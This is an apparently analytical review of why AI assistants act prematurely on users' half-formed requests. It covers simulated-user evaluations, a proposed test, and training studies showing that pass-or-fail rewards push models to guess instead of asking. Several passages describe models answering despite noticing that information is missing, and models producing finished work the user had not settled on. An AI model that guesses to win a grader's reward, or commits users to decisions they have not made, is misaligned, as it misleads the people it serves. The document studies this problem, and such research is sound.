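| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.497 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.496 | 0.514 | 0.498 |

Plans generally stopped improving after about five rounds. Shen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Llama did no better with the traveller's help than alone, and they found that these agents got stuck in loops. All four models are old now, so the method matters more than how the models ranked.

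The refinement gain uses the best plan from any round, so it can never be negative. GPT-4o's basic agent has a gain of 0.024 even though its last plan was slightly worse than its first. In five of the eight combinations in the table, the last plan scored lower than the first. A real traveller doesn't know which round was best, so the last plan's score seems a fairer measure.

The usability drop is more helpful because it reflects the harm from an assistant that takes too long to start. Claude Sonnet 4's best plans were about equally good with and without the planning step (0.681 and 0.680), but an impatient user would have lost 0.232 with the step and 0.138 without it.

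The simulated traveller had its preferences from the beginning, so this was another test of underspecified requests. A test with people who are deciding as they go would need a different score. Shen and colleagues describe an imagined client who tells a financial agent how much risk they can accept, receives a full investment plan, and then realises they had misjudged themselves. A score based on the client's first answers would be higher for an agent that stuck to those answers. It would be better to ask the client some time later whether the plan suited them.

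### A test with finished and unfinished messages

None of these studies measures how often an assistant acts on a thought that the user is still working out. A test could do so in four steps:

1. Recruit people who face real choices in their own work, some already made and some still open. Each person writes the message they would send to an assistant.
2. Before any reply arrives, the writer records whether they have decided. Two other people label the message without seeing that answer.
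3. The assistant replies. Raters note whether it delivered a finished product, offered a rough sketch, asked something or kept its answer short.
4. The writer says at once whether they wanted what they got, and a week later says what they did with it.

Finished and unfinished messages should come in pairs that match in topic, length and tone. Otherwise an assistant could pass the test by looking for phrases like "I've been wondering". In a few pairs the two messages should be identical, such as a request for a newsletter template sent by one editor who has decided and another who hasn't. These pairs show which replies work tolerably well for both people.

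Some writers may find it hard to say whether they have decided. Ram and colleagues' distinction between desires and intentions suggests an easier question: "Would you mind if the assistant did nothing about this today?"

In this invented example, two assistants, A and B, each receive 100 finished and 100 unfinished messages. A completes the work for 95 of the finished messages and 60 of the unfinished ones. B does so for 70 and 20. A therefore acts prematurely 60 times and delays needlessly 5 times, while B acts prematurely 20 times and delays needlessly 30 times.

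| Cost of a premature act | Cost of a needless delay | Total for A | Total for B | Better assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 305 | 20 × 5 + 30 × 1 = 130 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 60 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 75 | 20 × 1 + 30 × 3 = 110 | A |

The top row might suit an agent that can email every subscriber, and the bottom row might suit a chat assistant whose drafts are easy to ignore. With equal numbers of each kind of message, B is better whenever a premature act does more than 0.625 times as much harm as a needless delay.

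Real users won't send equal numbers of finished and unfinished messages, and this can reverse the result. Suppose 900 messages are finished and 100 are unfinished, and that each premature action counts as 5 points and each needless delay as 1, as in the top row. A now acts prematurely 60 times and delays needlessly 45 times, for a total of 345. B acts prematurely 20 times and delays needlessly 270 times, for a total of 370. A now has the slightly lower total, although neither assistant has changed. A developer therefore has to know how common unfinished messages are, and the Claude.ai study, though large, doesn't include that figure.

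B also looks better at telling the two kinds of message apart, since its rates differ by 50 points and A's by only 35. That is mostly an illusion. Psychologists measure this sort of ability with a quantity called d′:

d′ = z(share of finished messages acted on) − z(share of unfinished messages acted on)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. On the usual assumptions, d′ is 1.39 for A and 1.37 for B, so they are about equally good at recognising an undecided user, but B needs stronger evidence that the user has decided before it acts. An instruction to hold back might be enough to make A behave like B. A trainer who reports only the total cost could mistake such a shift for an improvement in recognising undecided users, so d′ is worth reporting too.

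### Where the test could go wrong

The labels are the most obvious weakness. In the coding study, two people who had refined the definitions together agreed on the user's type in only 71 of 90 sessions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66. The best model matched the agreed labels 69% of the time. The two people were also reading whole sessions, and judging from an opening message alone must be harder.

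If one label in five were wrong, A's rates of 95 and 60 would appear as 88 and 67, and B's 70 and 20 as 60 and 30. B would still do better with penalties of 5 and 1, and A with 1 and 3, but both would look much worse at telling the messages apart than they are. The writer's own answer is the better label, but asking writers whether they've decided may prompt them to decide. The test could ask only half the writers and check whether the other half behave differently.

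A harder problem is that people may like getting a finished document even if it's no use to them. The newsletter editor might give the announcement full marks for speed and polish and never send it. An assistant trained on those marks will learn to produce more announcements. This is a guess about how people would rate such work, but there is evidence that ratings can differ from results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played customers in conversations with a service agent. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed an automatic check of the outcome as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check has known faults, so the customers weren't necessarily wrong.

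The question a week later helps, because "I never sent it" is harder to confuse with politeness. The answer can still mislead, though, since the editor may have sent the announcement only because it was there.

The test could randomly give some undecided editors a finished monthly announcement and others two rough sketches, one monthly and one weekly. If many more people in the first group chose monthly, some of them probably did so because they were given a finished announcement. They might still be happy with the result, so satisfaction scores alone would miss the effect.

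### Whether simulated users could stand in

Recruiting people and contacting them again a week later is slow, and simulating them would be much cheaper. Zhou and colleagues have the most thorough evidence on whether simulation works. They ran 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 451 people and with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout.

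They scored each simulator out of 100 on how closely it resembled people, averaging six parts: style, how it gives information, how it seeks clarification, how it reacts to errors, how it rates the agent, and how often the agent succeeds with it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another.

Simulated users were wordier and more polite than real people, and they gave more of the relevant details up front. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated users like these make a test of premature commitment far too easy, because an assistant that acts on the first message will often be right if that message contains everything it needs.

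Other errors would make an undecided user too easy to spot. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns when playing a customer, compared with 7.3% for people. Zhou and colleagues score the match by dividing twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two, which gives GPT-4o 67 out of 100. Because the score compares only overall rates, a simulator that hedged in 7.3% of turns would score 100 even if it never hesitated where a person would.

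Simulators are also poor substitutes for people in the follow-up. GPT-5.1 rated the agents as considerably more human-like than people did, and its answers indicated more willingness to use them again.

Other studies broadly agree. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with 1,000 real conversations and found that simulated users tend not to introduce the friction that real users do. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, so a smaller difference between two assistants could come from the choice of simulator. Simulated users matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well.

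Simulators are improving, and one recent result is much more favourable. In *TRACER* (2026), judges who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked the real one more than 98% of the time when the simulator was a general-purpose model, but only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it was TRACER-7B, a model trained to play users. This shows that a simulator can write like a person, but not that its decisions form the way a person's do. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) still found a large gap on a different test, where real conversations beat the best simulator, UserLM-2.0, by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on covering the task. UserLM-2.0 is still very tempting to use because 100 usable conversations cost $0.11, against $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

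A simulator might also measure the size of a change correctly even if its scores are at the wrong level. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues that found similar trends in people and their simulated twins. If that held here, simulated users could rank A and B correctly even if every score were too high.

However, the people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were also playing a role. Each was given a written goal to complete, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A simulator that copied them perfectly would show how people pursue a goal they were given. Simulators have not yet been compared with people who are still choosing a goal.

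Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking holds. Simulated users have a goal, so in this test they could reasonably send many of the finished messages. The unfinished ones should come from people with a decision of their own to make, even if that means testing a few hundred messages instead of many thousands.

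## The argument that training for automated work rewards early commitment

A developer whose assistant keeps acting on unfinished messages will want to know where the habit comes from. One explanation blames the way developers train models to do whole jobs alone. Different writers supply different parts of it, and put together it goes like this:

1. Developers prize models that complete work without help.
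2. They therefore train models on tasks with complete instructions and an automatic check.
3. No user is present during training to answer a question.
4. Asking or waiting therefore earns no reward.
5. The model learns to treat every message as a task to finish.
6. The habit carries over to ordinary conversation, where the user may still be deciding.

Published documents support premises 1 to 3, at least for some developers, and premise 4 follows from them by arithmetic. Premises 5 and 6 are inferences.

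### What developers have published

Evidence that developers value autonomy is easy to find. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to an older coding model, recommends a prompt that OpenAI tuned against internal tests for several qualities, including "bias for action". The prompt tells the agent to make reasonable assumptions and not to end its turn with clarifications "unless truly blocked". OpenAI also suggests a non-interactive mode for evaluations, but acknowledges that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable".

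It's harder to show that developers value autonomy more than collaboration. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that research concentrates on automating tasks partly because benchmarks score only what an agent completes alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), a position paper, argues that such benchmarks implicitly aim at replacing people. Neither claim is based on measurements of what developers want. Shen and colleagues mention convenience as another motive for judging an agent by one finished output.

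The evidence about training tasks is much better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes coding tasks for reinforcement learning, each with a problem statement, a copy of the code, a reference solution and a program to check the result. The problem statement and visible code had to specify the requested behaviour sufficiently, and the developers discarded tasks that failed their checks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also filtered tasks, using an AI judge to assess whether each task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. The researchers trained an internal version of Qwen-Turbo on the tasks that passed, and it improved on a range of coding evaluations. Agents that operate a computer through its screen need complete tasks too. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires every training run to end in a signal that a program can verify, so the instruction, starting conditions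 and reward have to agree.

But the "therefore" in premise 2 is doubtful. Vague tasks make the reward unreliable, which is why these researchers remove them. If the instructions don't mention something that the tests check, a model can do good work and still fail. A developer who cared only about collaboration would have the same problem with automatic checks, so vague tasks could disappear from training even if nobody valued autonomy.

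Some training set-ups clearly have no user. *SWE-World* (2026) describes the usual set-up for coding agents as an agent, a codebase and an environment that runs the code. The agent can edit files and execute commands, and it receives a reward of 1 if its work passes every required test and 0 otherwise. *SWE-World* replaces the real environment with two trained models that predict the results of commands and tests, but neither plays a user.

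Premise 3 is too strong, though, as a claim about all training. *UserRL* (2025) makes the user part of the agent's training environment. Lin and Tomlin's *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (2025) lists six environments with simulated users, for jobs such as customer service, shopping and coding. However, it also notes that developers had so far applied reinforcement learning to areas like maths and code, where answers are easy to check. None of these documents shows how much of a leading assistant's training includes a user.

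Adding a simulated user to training may not help much if that user is too easy to please. Lin and Tomlin describe a simulated shopper who wants a first espresso machine and accepts any reasonable one the agent offers. A real buyer might be put off by a machine that needs scrubbing every week. Training with the simulated shopper can therefore reward an agent for recommending a machine straight away, even though the shopper is there to answer questions.

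### What asking earns

The rule for when to ask also applies to a model in training, with reward in place of the user's benefit. The table uses the earlier values, V = 10 for a right result, L = 5 for a wrong one and c = 1 for a question.

| Training task | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 10 | 9 |
| Vague, 70% chance of guessing right, nobody replies | 5.5 | 4.5 |
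| Vague, 70% chance of guessing right, user replies | 5.5 | 9 |

On a complete task, the model already has what it needs, so asking a question only lowers its reward from 10 to 9. If the task is vague and nobody replies, the model has to guess anyway and loses 1 for asking. Asking is better only when the task is vague and a user replies, which gives the model a reward of 9.

A pass-or-fail reward can favour guessing even more. Under the rule that *SWE-World* describes, failing the tests earns 0, so a wrong attempt costs no more than submitting nothing. That makes L zero, and a guess with a 5% chance of passing is worth more than stopping to ask. *UI-Mate* has a condition that guarantees something similar. The checking program R must give

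R(starting state) = 0 and R(finished state) = 1.

An agent that ends its run with a question before changing anything leaves the computer in its starting state, so it is certain to earn a reward of 0. If the agent could ask and then carry on without penalty, the question wouldn't lower its reward, but it wouldn't raise the reward either unless somebody answered.

Developers could mix in some vague tasks in which a user answers the model's questions. If these make up a share s of all tasks and the rest are fully specified, a model that always acts earns 10 − 4.5s on average, and one that always asks earns 9. Always asking therefore earns more only if s is above about 22%.

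The best policy is to ask only when something is missing. If 10% of the tasks are vague, this policy scores 9.9 points per task on average, compared with 9.55 for always acting and 9 for always asking. So training rewards asking selectively even when few tasks are vague, but by only 0.35 points more than always acting. To get those extra points, the model has to notice which requests have something missing, and the wording often gives no sign.

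### From a reward to a habit

The filtering that supports premise 2 causes a problem for premise 5. If developers remove the vague tasks, the model is never rewarded for guessing on them. It is rewarded for acting on complete requests, which is what it should do, so the fault can appear only on kinds of request that training left out.

A model would earn the same reward on those tasks whether it acted on every message or only when the request was complete, because it would do the same work either way. It might also learn something narrower, such as to start work when it has a code repository and a set of tools, and this might never affect a chat about newsletters. The step from a training reward to behaviour in a different setting is therefore the weakest in the argument.

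The Beam developers counted visible code as part of the specification, so a model trained on their tasks might learn that whatever a message leaves out is somewhere in the files. That assumption is useful in a repository, because it spares the user questions that the agent can answer by looking. If the newsletter editor gave such an assistant access to their folders, it might read two years of back issues, but it wouldn't find a decision about going monthly. It could easily mistake all that material for a complete request. This is speculation, but such training could make a model commit too early without teaching it to treat every message as an order.

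How often the model asks for clarification during training also matters. Reinforcement learning mostly changes behaviour that the model tries. If the model hardly ever asks, few runs will provide evidence that asking earns less reward, and it may keep the tendency it had before, which could come from imitation or preference training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, for instance, trace early guessing to training for helpfulness, which needn't involve automated work.

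OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide to two models that search the web and write long reports, describes behaviour that fits the argument. These models expect "fully-formed prompts up front" and start work without asking for missing context. In ChatGPT, a different model first asks clarifying questions and rewrites the request. But the guide doesn't attribute this behaviour to training rewards, and OpenAI may just have decided to give the questions to a separate model.

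Other cases fit the argument less well. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that testers could leave alone with engineering tasks for many hours. In emotional conversations, the same model asks what kind of support the user wants, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to numbered advice. If practice at autonomous work carried over to conversation, we would expect the opposite. This evidence is weak because it consists of staff impressions that Anthropic calls illustrative, and other training could have produced the change. The card also reports that the model tends to wind down conversations before the user expects it, which is closer to what the argument predicts.

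According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may respond to unclear intent by proposing a next step and waiting for confirmation. One of the strongest current models, which OpenAI recommends for its most demanding work, therefore sometimes waits without being told to. OpenAI also gives developers prompts to make it keep going, one of which begins "Bias towards action". These prompts support the claim that developers value completion, but the model's default behavior counts against the claim that it must learn to treat everything as a task.

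An assistant may also act early because these prompts instruct it to, whatever its training rewarded. Anyone investigating a particular assistant should read its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) before blaming reinforcement learning and, if possible, run the same messages without that prompt.

Instructions can also make an agent more likely to ask questions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a Plan mode in which it asks clarifying questions before it writes code. OpenAI also advises people who have only a rough idea to ask Codex to interview them. If an agent can ask questions when told to, its training may have affected only how readily it asks them. But someone who is thinking aloud is unlikely to switch on Plan mode first.

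### Blaming the interface, the tool or the role

The AI company Thinking Machines makes the complaint about priorities most directly in *Interaction Models* (May 2026), which argues that labs often treat autonomous work as a model's most important capability, and that today's models and interfaces therefore aren't optimised for people to stay involved. For the claim about labs, it cites a study of the length of tasks AI can complete, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That study shows that evaluators measure autonomy, but not that labs consider it the most important capability.

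Thinking Machines then puts much of the blame on the turn-based interface. The model takes in nothing while the user is typing, and nothing new while it is writing its reply, unless the user interrupts. Thinking Machines argues that people get pushed out because "the interface has no room for them". If that's right, even a model with excellent judgement could commit too early. A colleague who began describing the monthly schedule would stop on seeing the editor frown, but an assistant will finish both documents unless the editor interrupts it.

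Taking turns does make a bad guess slower to correct, but that is a reason for an assistant to write less or ask sooner, and a turn can be as short as one sentence. The company also has a stake in the diagnosis, since the same post announces its models for continuous, real-time conversation.

The post supports its case by quoting an unnamed "recent frontier model card". The passage comes from Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, with the model's name replaced by "[our model]". Anthropic found the benefits less clear when people worked with the model interactively, and better when it ran for a long time by itself. But Anthropic reports that some users found the model too slow, not that it ignored them or started before they were ready, and Anthropic doesn't connect the problem to training.

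The text around the quotation is more revealing. It summarises the new way of working as "describe the task spec and how to verify progress, and come back later". This works very well for someone who has a specification. The newsletter editor has none, and couldn't say how to verify progress towards a decision they haven't made. Elsewhere in the card, though, Anthropic reports that researchers could brainstorm with the model as they would with a colleague, so the card is weak evidence that autonomy displaces collaboration.

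In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and Google's James Manyika distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers, which work without oversight, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useful only to someone who has the expertise. They argue that AI can be either, but not both at once in the same task. A tool that tries to automate a task and falls short, they argue, also makes a bad collaborator, because it gets in the way of the person who has to step in.

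One of their examples is CheXpert, an AI system that reads chest X-rays. It did better than two-thirds of the radiologists in an experiment, yet giving radiologists its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The system couldn't use patients' histories or discuss a disagreement, so a doctor could only accept its estimate or overrule it. The newsletter editor is in a similar position with a finished announcement. They can send it or throw it away, but it doesn't help them think about whether to go monthly.

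This argument is about design and doesn't need the premises about reward. CheXpert's designers built it to read scans alone, which nobody can do in a hospital, so its problem wasn't a bad habit carried over from another setting. Autor and Manyika also describe AMIE, a medical system from Google that asks follow-up questions when it is unsure, so they evidently think designers can choose to build systems differently. Their forecast has held up less well. They expected AI to remain unready for full automation, in most meaningful senses, for most of the next decade, but within eight months Anthropic's testers were leaving a model alone with tasks lasting many hours.

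Edward Yang, writing as ezyang in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (January 2026), blames the role that developers give the model. He imagines asking a coding agent for a simple calculator and also getting a crash-reporting system and a test suite. That would be ridiculous for a throwaway script, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if the user planned to release the program. A senior engineer works out which situation they are in, whereas a helpful assistant is obliged first of all to follow the instruction.

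Yang then imagines a very senior engineer who has just joined a company to lead a project lasting several years. This person would read the documentation, talk to people, ask questions and try some small tasks, rather than say "Sure, I can help with that!" and start coding. Users would find the same behaviour odd in an assistant. They may tolerate a few questions about the task, but not questions about the organisation's priorities for the next six months.

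If Yang is right, the fault comes from training a model to be an assistant, and a more autonomous worker would ask more questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex prompt uses the same job title for nearly the opposite behaviour, describing the model as an "autonomous senior engineer" who, once the user has given a direction, plans, implements and tests without waiting for further prompts. The two descriptions are compatible if "a direction" means a settled goal, but the prompt doesn't explain how to tell whether the user has one.

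### Replies to the argument

Many users want to delegate, so one could reply that training may encourage models to act but that the result usually isn't a fault. Someone who asks for a bug fix before lunch would like to come back to a fixed bug, and a model that stops to ask a routine question wastes the break. Autor and Manyika, who favour collaboration in many jobs, agree that nobody should have to collaborate with a car's transmission. This is a fair defence of acting on finished requests, which may well be most requests. But it doesn't help people whose requests are unfinished, and it gives developers no reason to treat the two kinds alike.

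Another reply is that stronger models will infer what users mean. Yang acknowledges that a smart model with enough context about a project might work out the details that nobody wrote down. In the arithmetic, better inference raises p, the chance of guessing right. With these values, the model should act rather than ask once p exceeds about 93%. At p = 0.95, for example, acting is worth 9.25 and asking 9.

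This kind of inference works on underspecified requests, where the user has a goal to infer. Anthropic's card reports that Mythos Preview improved greatly at "navigating ambiguity when there is a clearly defined outcome", but an undecided user has no such outcome. *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark that tests command-line agents on both tasks and collaboration, found that strong task results did not imply strong collaboration.

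The most interesting reply is that training for automated work might instead reward asking, because a good autonomous worker has to know when to ask. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start can waste a whole day. If this raises L from 5 to 50, the agent should ask whenever it is less than about 98% sure. OpenAI's advice for GPT-6.2 has the same logic. It gives the model a lot of encouragement to continue, but also tells it to stop and clarify when the scope changes significantly, when the user needs to make a decision, or before an irreversible action.

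The penalty for asking can also fall. GPT-6.2 can send the user a question through a separate tool and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If that cuts c from 1 to 0.1, with L back at 5, a question is worthwhile until the model is more than 99% sure. The user still has to read the question, so the user may benefit less than the agent.

Training can teach an assistant to ask before acting only if some runs contain a question whose answer changes the result, and someone or something answers it. A fully specified task with an automatic check doesn't meet this condition, however long it is or however much autonomy it demands. Lin and Tomlin point out that some of the hardest problems are hard to define rather than hard to solve, and so need more interaction. Developers who want agents for such problems have a commercial reason to include users in training.

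Training a model to ask before it acts could still produce one that asks the wrong questions. If every simulated user has a finished specification and the model is rewarded for extracting the parts the user hasn't stated, it might learn to answer "I've been wondering whether the newsletter should go monthly" with "Which month would you like to start, and will you offer refunds?" That reply treats the change as decided when the user is still considering it.

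## What the evidence says about the cause

If training on fully specified tasks that are checked automatically teaches a model to commit early, the model should guess more readily after that training than before it. Several experiments have made this comparison. But the oldest evidence points to preference training for chat, which developers used before they trained models for long automated work.

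### The case against preference training

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models with people at the same point in the same conversation. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which a supporter comforted someone, a teacher taught English, or a persuader asked for a donation. At each of the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turns, a model received the conversation so far and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages, looking for three acts that help two speakers understand each other:

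- **Clarification** checks what the other person meant, as in "Oh, like a head girl?"
- **Follow-up** asks for more about something the speaker has understood, as in "Are you happy about the new position?"
- **Acknowledgment** only signals understanding, as in "I see."

Human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages and asked for clarification in 3.1%. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8% and never asked for clarification. The researchers also used Cohen's kappa to measure whether a model asked these questions at the same points as the human did, so a model that asked something in every message would score badly.

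To look for a cause, researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and saved ten versions during each stage of training. Imitation training had no detectable effect on the model's agreement with the humans. Agreement then fell during preference training with DPO, where its correlation with the amount of training averaged −0.79 across the three acts.

That figure does not show that the model asked less often. Clarifications rose from 0.47% of messages after imitation to 0.93% after preference training, a difference small enough to be chance. Follow-ups fell from 20.0% to 16.0%, and acknowledgments rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. A correlation also doesn't give the size of a change, and for clarifications kappa fell only from about 0.12 to 0.10. A set of Llama 7B models trained on real people's preferences provides slightly stronger evidence. DPO reduced the three acts by 12.1% on average and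 agreement by 42.5%. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced them by 7.0% and 39.0%.

The training data suggests a reason. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic preference dataset that the researchers used for Mistral, 13.77% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of dispreferred ones. A model trained on these pairs sees questions more often on the losing side. But the count includes every kind of question, even a rhetorical one, and an answer with a question in it may have lost for some other reason. (Shaikh and colleagues also give 18.35% as the rate for the whole dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the lower rate among preferred answers, so one of the figures may be a slip.)

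None of this training involved automated work. If preference training for chat caused assistants to act on half-formed requests, they were already doing so before anyone rewarded them for passing unit tests, and later training could only have strengthened the habit.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests how preference training might teach assistants to guess instead of asking. Annotators usually compare two possible next replies without seeing what would follow. A complete answer based on a guess looks more useful than a question, because the benefit of asking comes only a turn later. The researchers instead had simulated users answer the questions, then based the preferences on the final answers. Models trained this way scored 4–5% better than models trained on ordinary labels. This supports the explanation,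 though the gain is modest and the test covered short factual questions.

Automated judges may add to the problem. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines cases where human annotators disagreed, often because the prompt was underspecified. It reports that on one dataset a language-model judge still picked a winner in 73.8% of these cases, about as often as when annotators clearly agreed (73.1%). Such a judge could penalise a model for asking what the user meant.

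A later study of logs of people using assistants, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that models ask less than people do. The models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up. But logs from finished products can't show which stage of training is responsible.

### Before and after each stage

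The closest thing to a replication of the training result conflicts with it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The benchmark contains questions that have no definite answer as worded, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the owner hasn't mentioned. A model passes by asking for clarification, expressing uncertainty or declining to answer.

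Imitation training made Tülu much worse at handling questions that lacked necessary context. Preference training improved its handling of most kinds of question, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then made it worse again. The effects of the first two stages are nearly the opposite of the 2023 result. However, the two studies used different training data and measured different things, since a model can pass *AbstentionBench* by giving a caveat without asking a question. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that Tülu's imitation examples contained few underspecified questions. Preference training may well discourage questions when its data discourages them, but the two studies together don't show that it necessarily does so.

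*AbstentionBench* reports, in its best-known result, that reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. This is only indirect evidence against verifiable rewards, because the two reasoning models in the comparison, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. They may have copied its habits without ever being rewarded for a right answer.

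*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested s1.1 in a similar way, by removing a necessary number from school maths problems. The model detected the omission and declined to answer in 16.0% of cases, compared with 44.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model it was trained from, even though its responses were more than twenty times as long. On harder competition problems, both models abstained in 15.4% of cases. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 55.7% of the school problems, more than any of the five ordinary models tested. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain more. Reasoning training therefore doesn't always produce the fault.

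A better test is to train one model with verifiable rewards on complete problems and compare its behaviour before and after. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with four models and about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

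All four models refused unanswerable questions less often after the training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, ended up refusing only 8% of unanswerable word problems. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. For three of the models, refusal rates rose to between 70% and 99% on two of the tests and between 73% and 90% on the other. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely changed on unanswerable maths.

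*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. It gives the most credit for asking for the missing fact, less for an answer that depends on that fact ("if the rate is r, the total is 12r"), and still less for abstaining. In the final column of the table, about 30% of the training problems had something missing.

| Missing-premise score | Before reinforcement learning | After training on complete problems | After training that included incomplete ones |
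|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.81 | 8.66 | 51.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.20 | 5.29 | 57.20 |

As Qwen3-8B got worse at handling missing facts, its accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, rose from 37% to 65%. A developer who tested it only on complete problems would have missed the decline.

These results are the strongest evidence for the argument about automated work. Training on complete problems made the models more willing to guess, even though nobody had rewarded them for guessing on incomplete ones. The final column also shows that reinforcement learning does not in itself cause this, because the models' behaviour reversed when their reinforcement learning continued with different problems and a reward for stopping.

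There is some evidence that the effects of training carry over to other settings. Shi and colleagues trained models on maths, but the models also refused less often on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The newsletter editor's case is still very different from these tests. Every test question asked for an answer, so the models only had to notice that they couldn't give one, whereas someone who is thinking aloud may not be asking a question at all.

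Including the unanswerable problems in training also lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on ordinary school maths from 90% to 85%. Some of the training examples were faulty, since the researchers judged only about 87% of a sample to be properly unanswerable.

### Why a right-or-wrong grade favours guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation for results like these. A test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else favours guessing, because saying "I don't know" or asking a question scores 0. A pass-or-fail reward in training favours guessing for the same reason.

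Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points, and the model's best guess has probability p of being right. Guessing earns

p − (1 − p)k,

which is above zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and set the penalty to t / (1 − t), so that answering pays only when the model is more than t sure. A threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9 points, and one of 75% needs 3 (the paper prints 2).

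"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent's changes to real code pass unit tests. Developers who choose between versions of a model by these scores will tend to keep the one that guesses, whatever reward they used in training.

If Kalai and colleagues are right, the problem comes from grading that doesn't penalize wrong answers, and coding agents are one example among many. A multiple-choice science exam involves no tools or long tasks, yet it favours guessing just as much as SWE-bench does.

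Their theory doesn't fully cover half-formed requests, as they acknowledge, because it defines errors using only the prompt and the response. If someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the assistant describes mobiles, the answer doesn't count as an error because the user didn't specify landlines in the prompt. A finished announcement about a monthly newsletter wouldn't count as an error either, for the same reason.

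### Whether the rival explanations fit

Models sometimes answer even after identifying missing information in their reasoning, so losing track of the conversation is probably not the only reason they commit early. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe a problem about a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute but has no stated opening rate. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-4B often identifies this gap within a few sentences, then assumes a rate and calculates a price. Across their tests, when the model's reasoning identified a gap, the model still answered more than 40% of the time.

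Qwen3-4B handled 47.0% of unanswerable questions correctly. Adding two sentences that told it to answer if it could and abstain if it couldn't raised this to 74.8%. Li and Gu then trained the model to behave as if it had been given this instruction even when it hadn't. Ten small training steps on the payphone problem alone raised the score to 86.1% on questions that included history and science. The same training on a version of the problem that included the missing rate left the score at 45.8%. A model seems very unlikely to learn to detect missing information in general from one problem, so this one could probably detect many gaps already and had learned to answer anyway.

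Weak tracking of the request doesn't explain why the models in the 2025 sharding study attempted database queries on the first turn, when there was almost nothing to track. It does explain other failures, such as using a value the user has withdrawn, and reminders of the current request reduce those.

Users' requests may also be part of the cause, but vague wording alone doesn't seem to explain why assistants skip questions. Most of the requests in the large Claude.ai study were loosely worded, and in 41% of conversations the user wanted the whole output at once. But in the 2023 experiment, human supporters and teachers who received the same messages as the models asked more questions. Developers using coding agents also objected to about half of the agents' turns, which suggests they didn't simply want output, although many objections concerned bugs.

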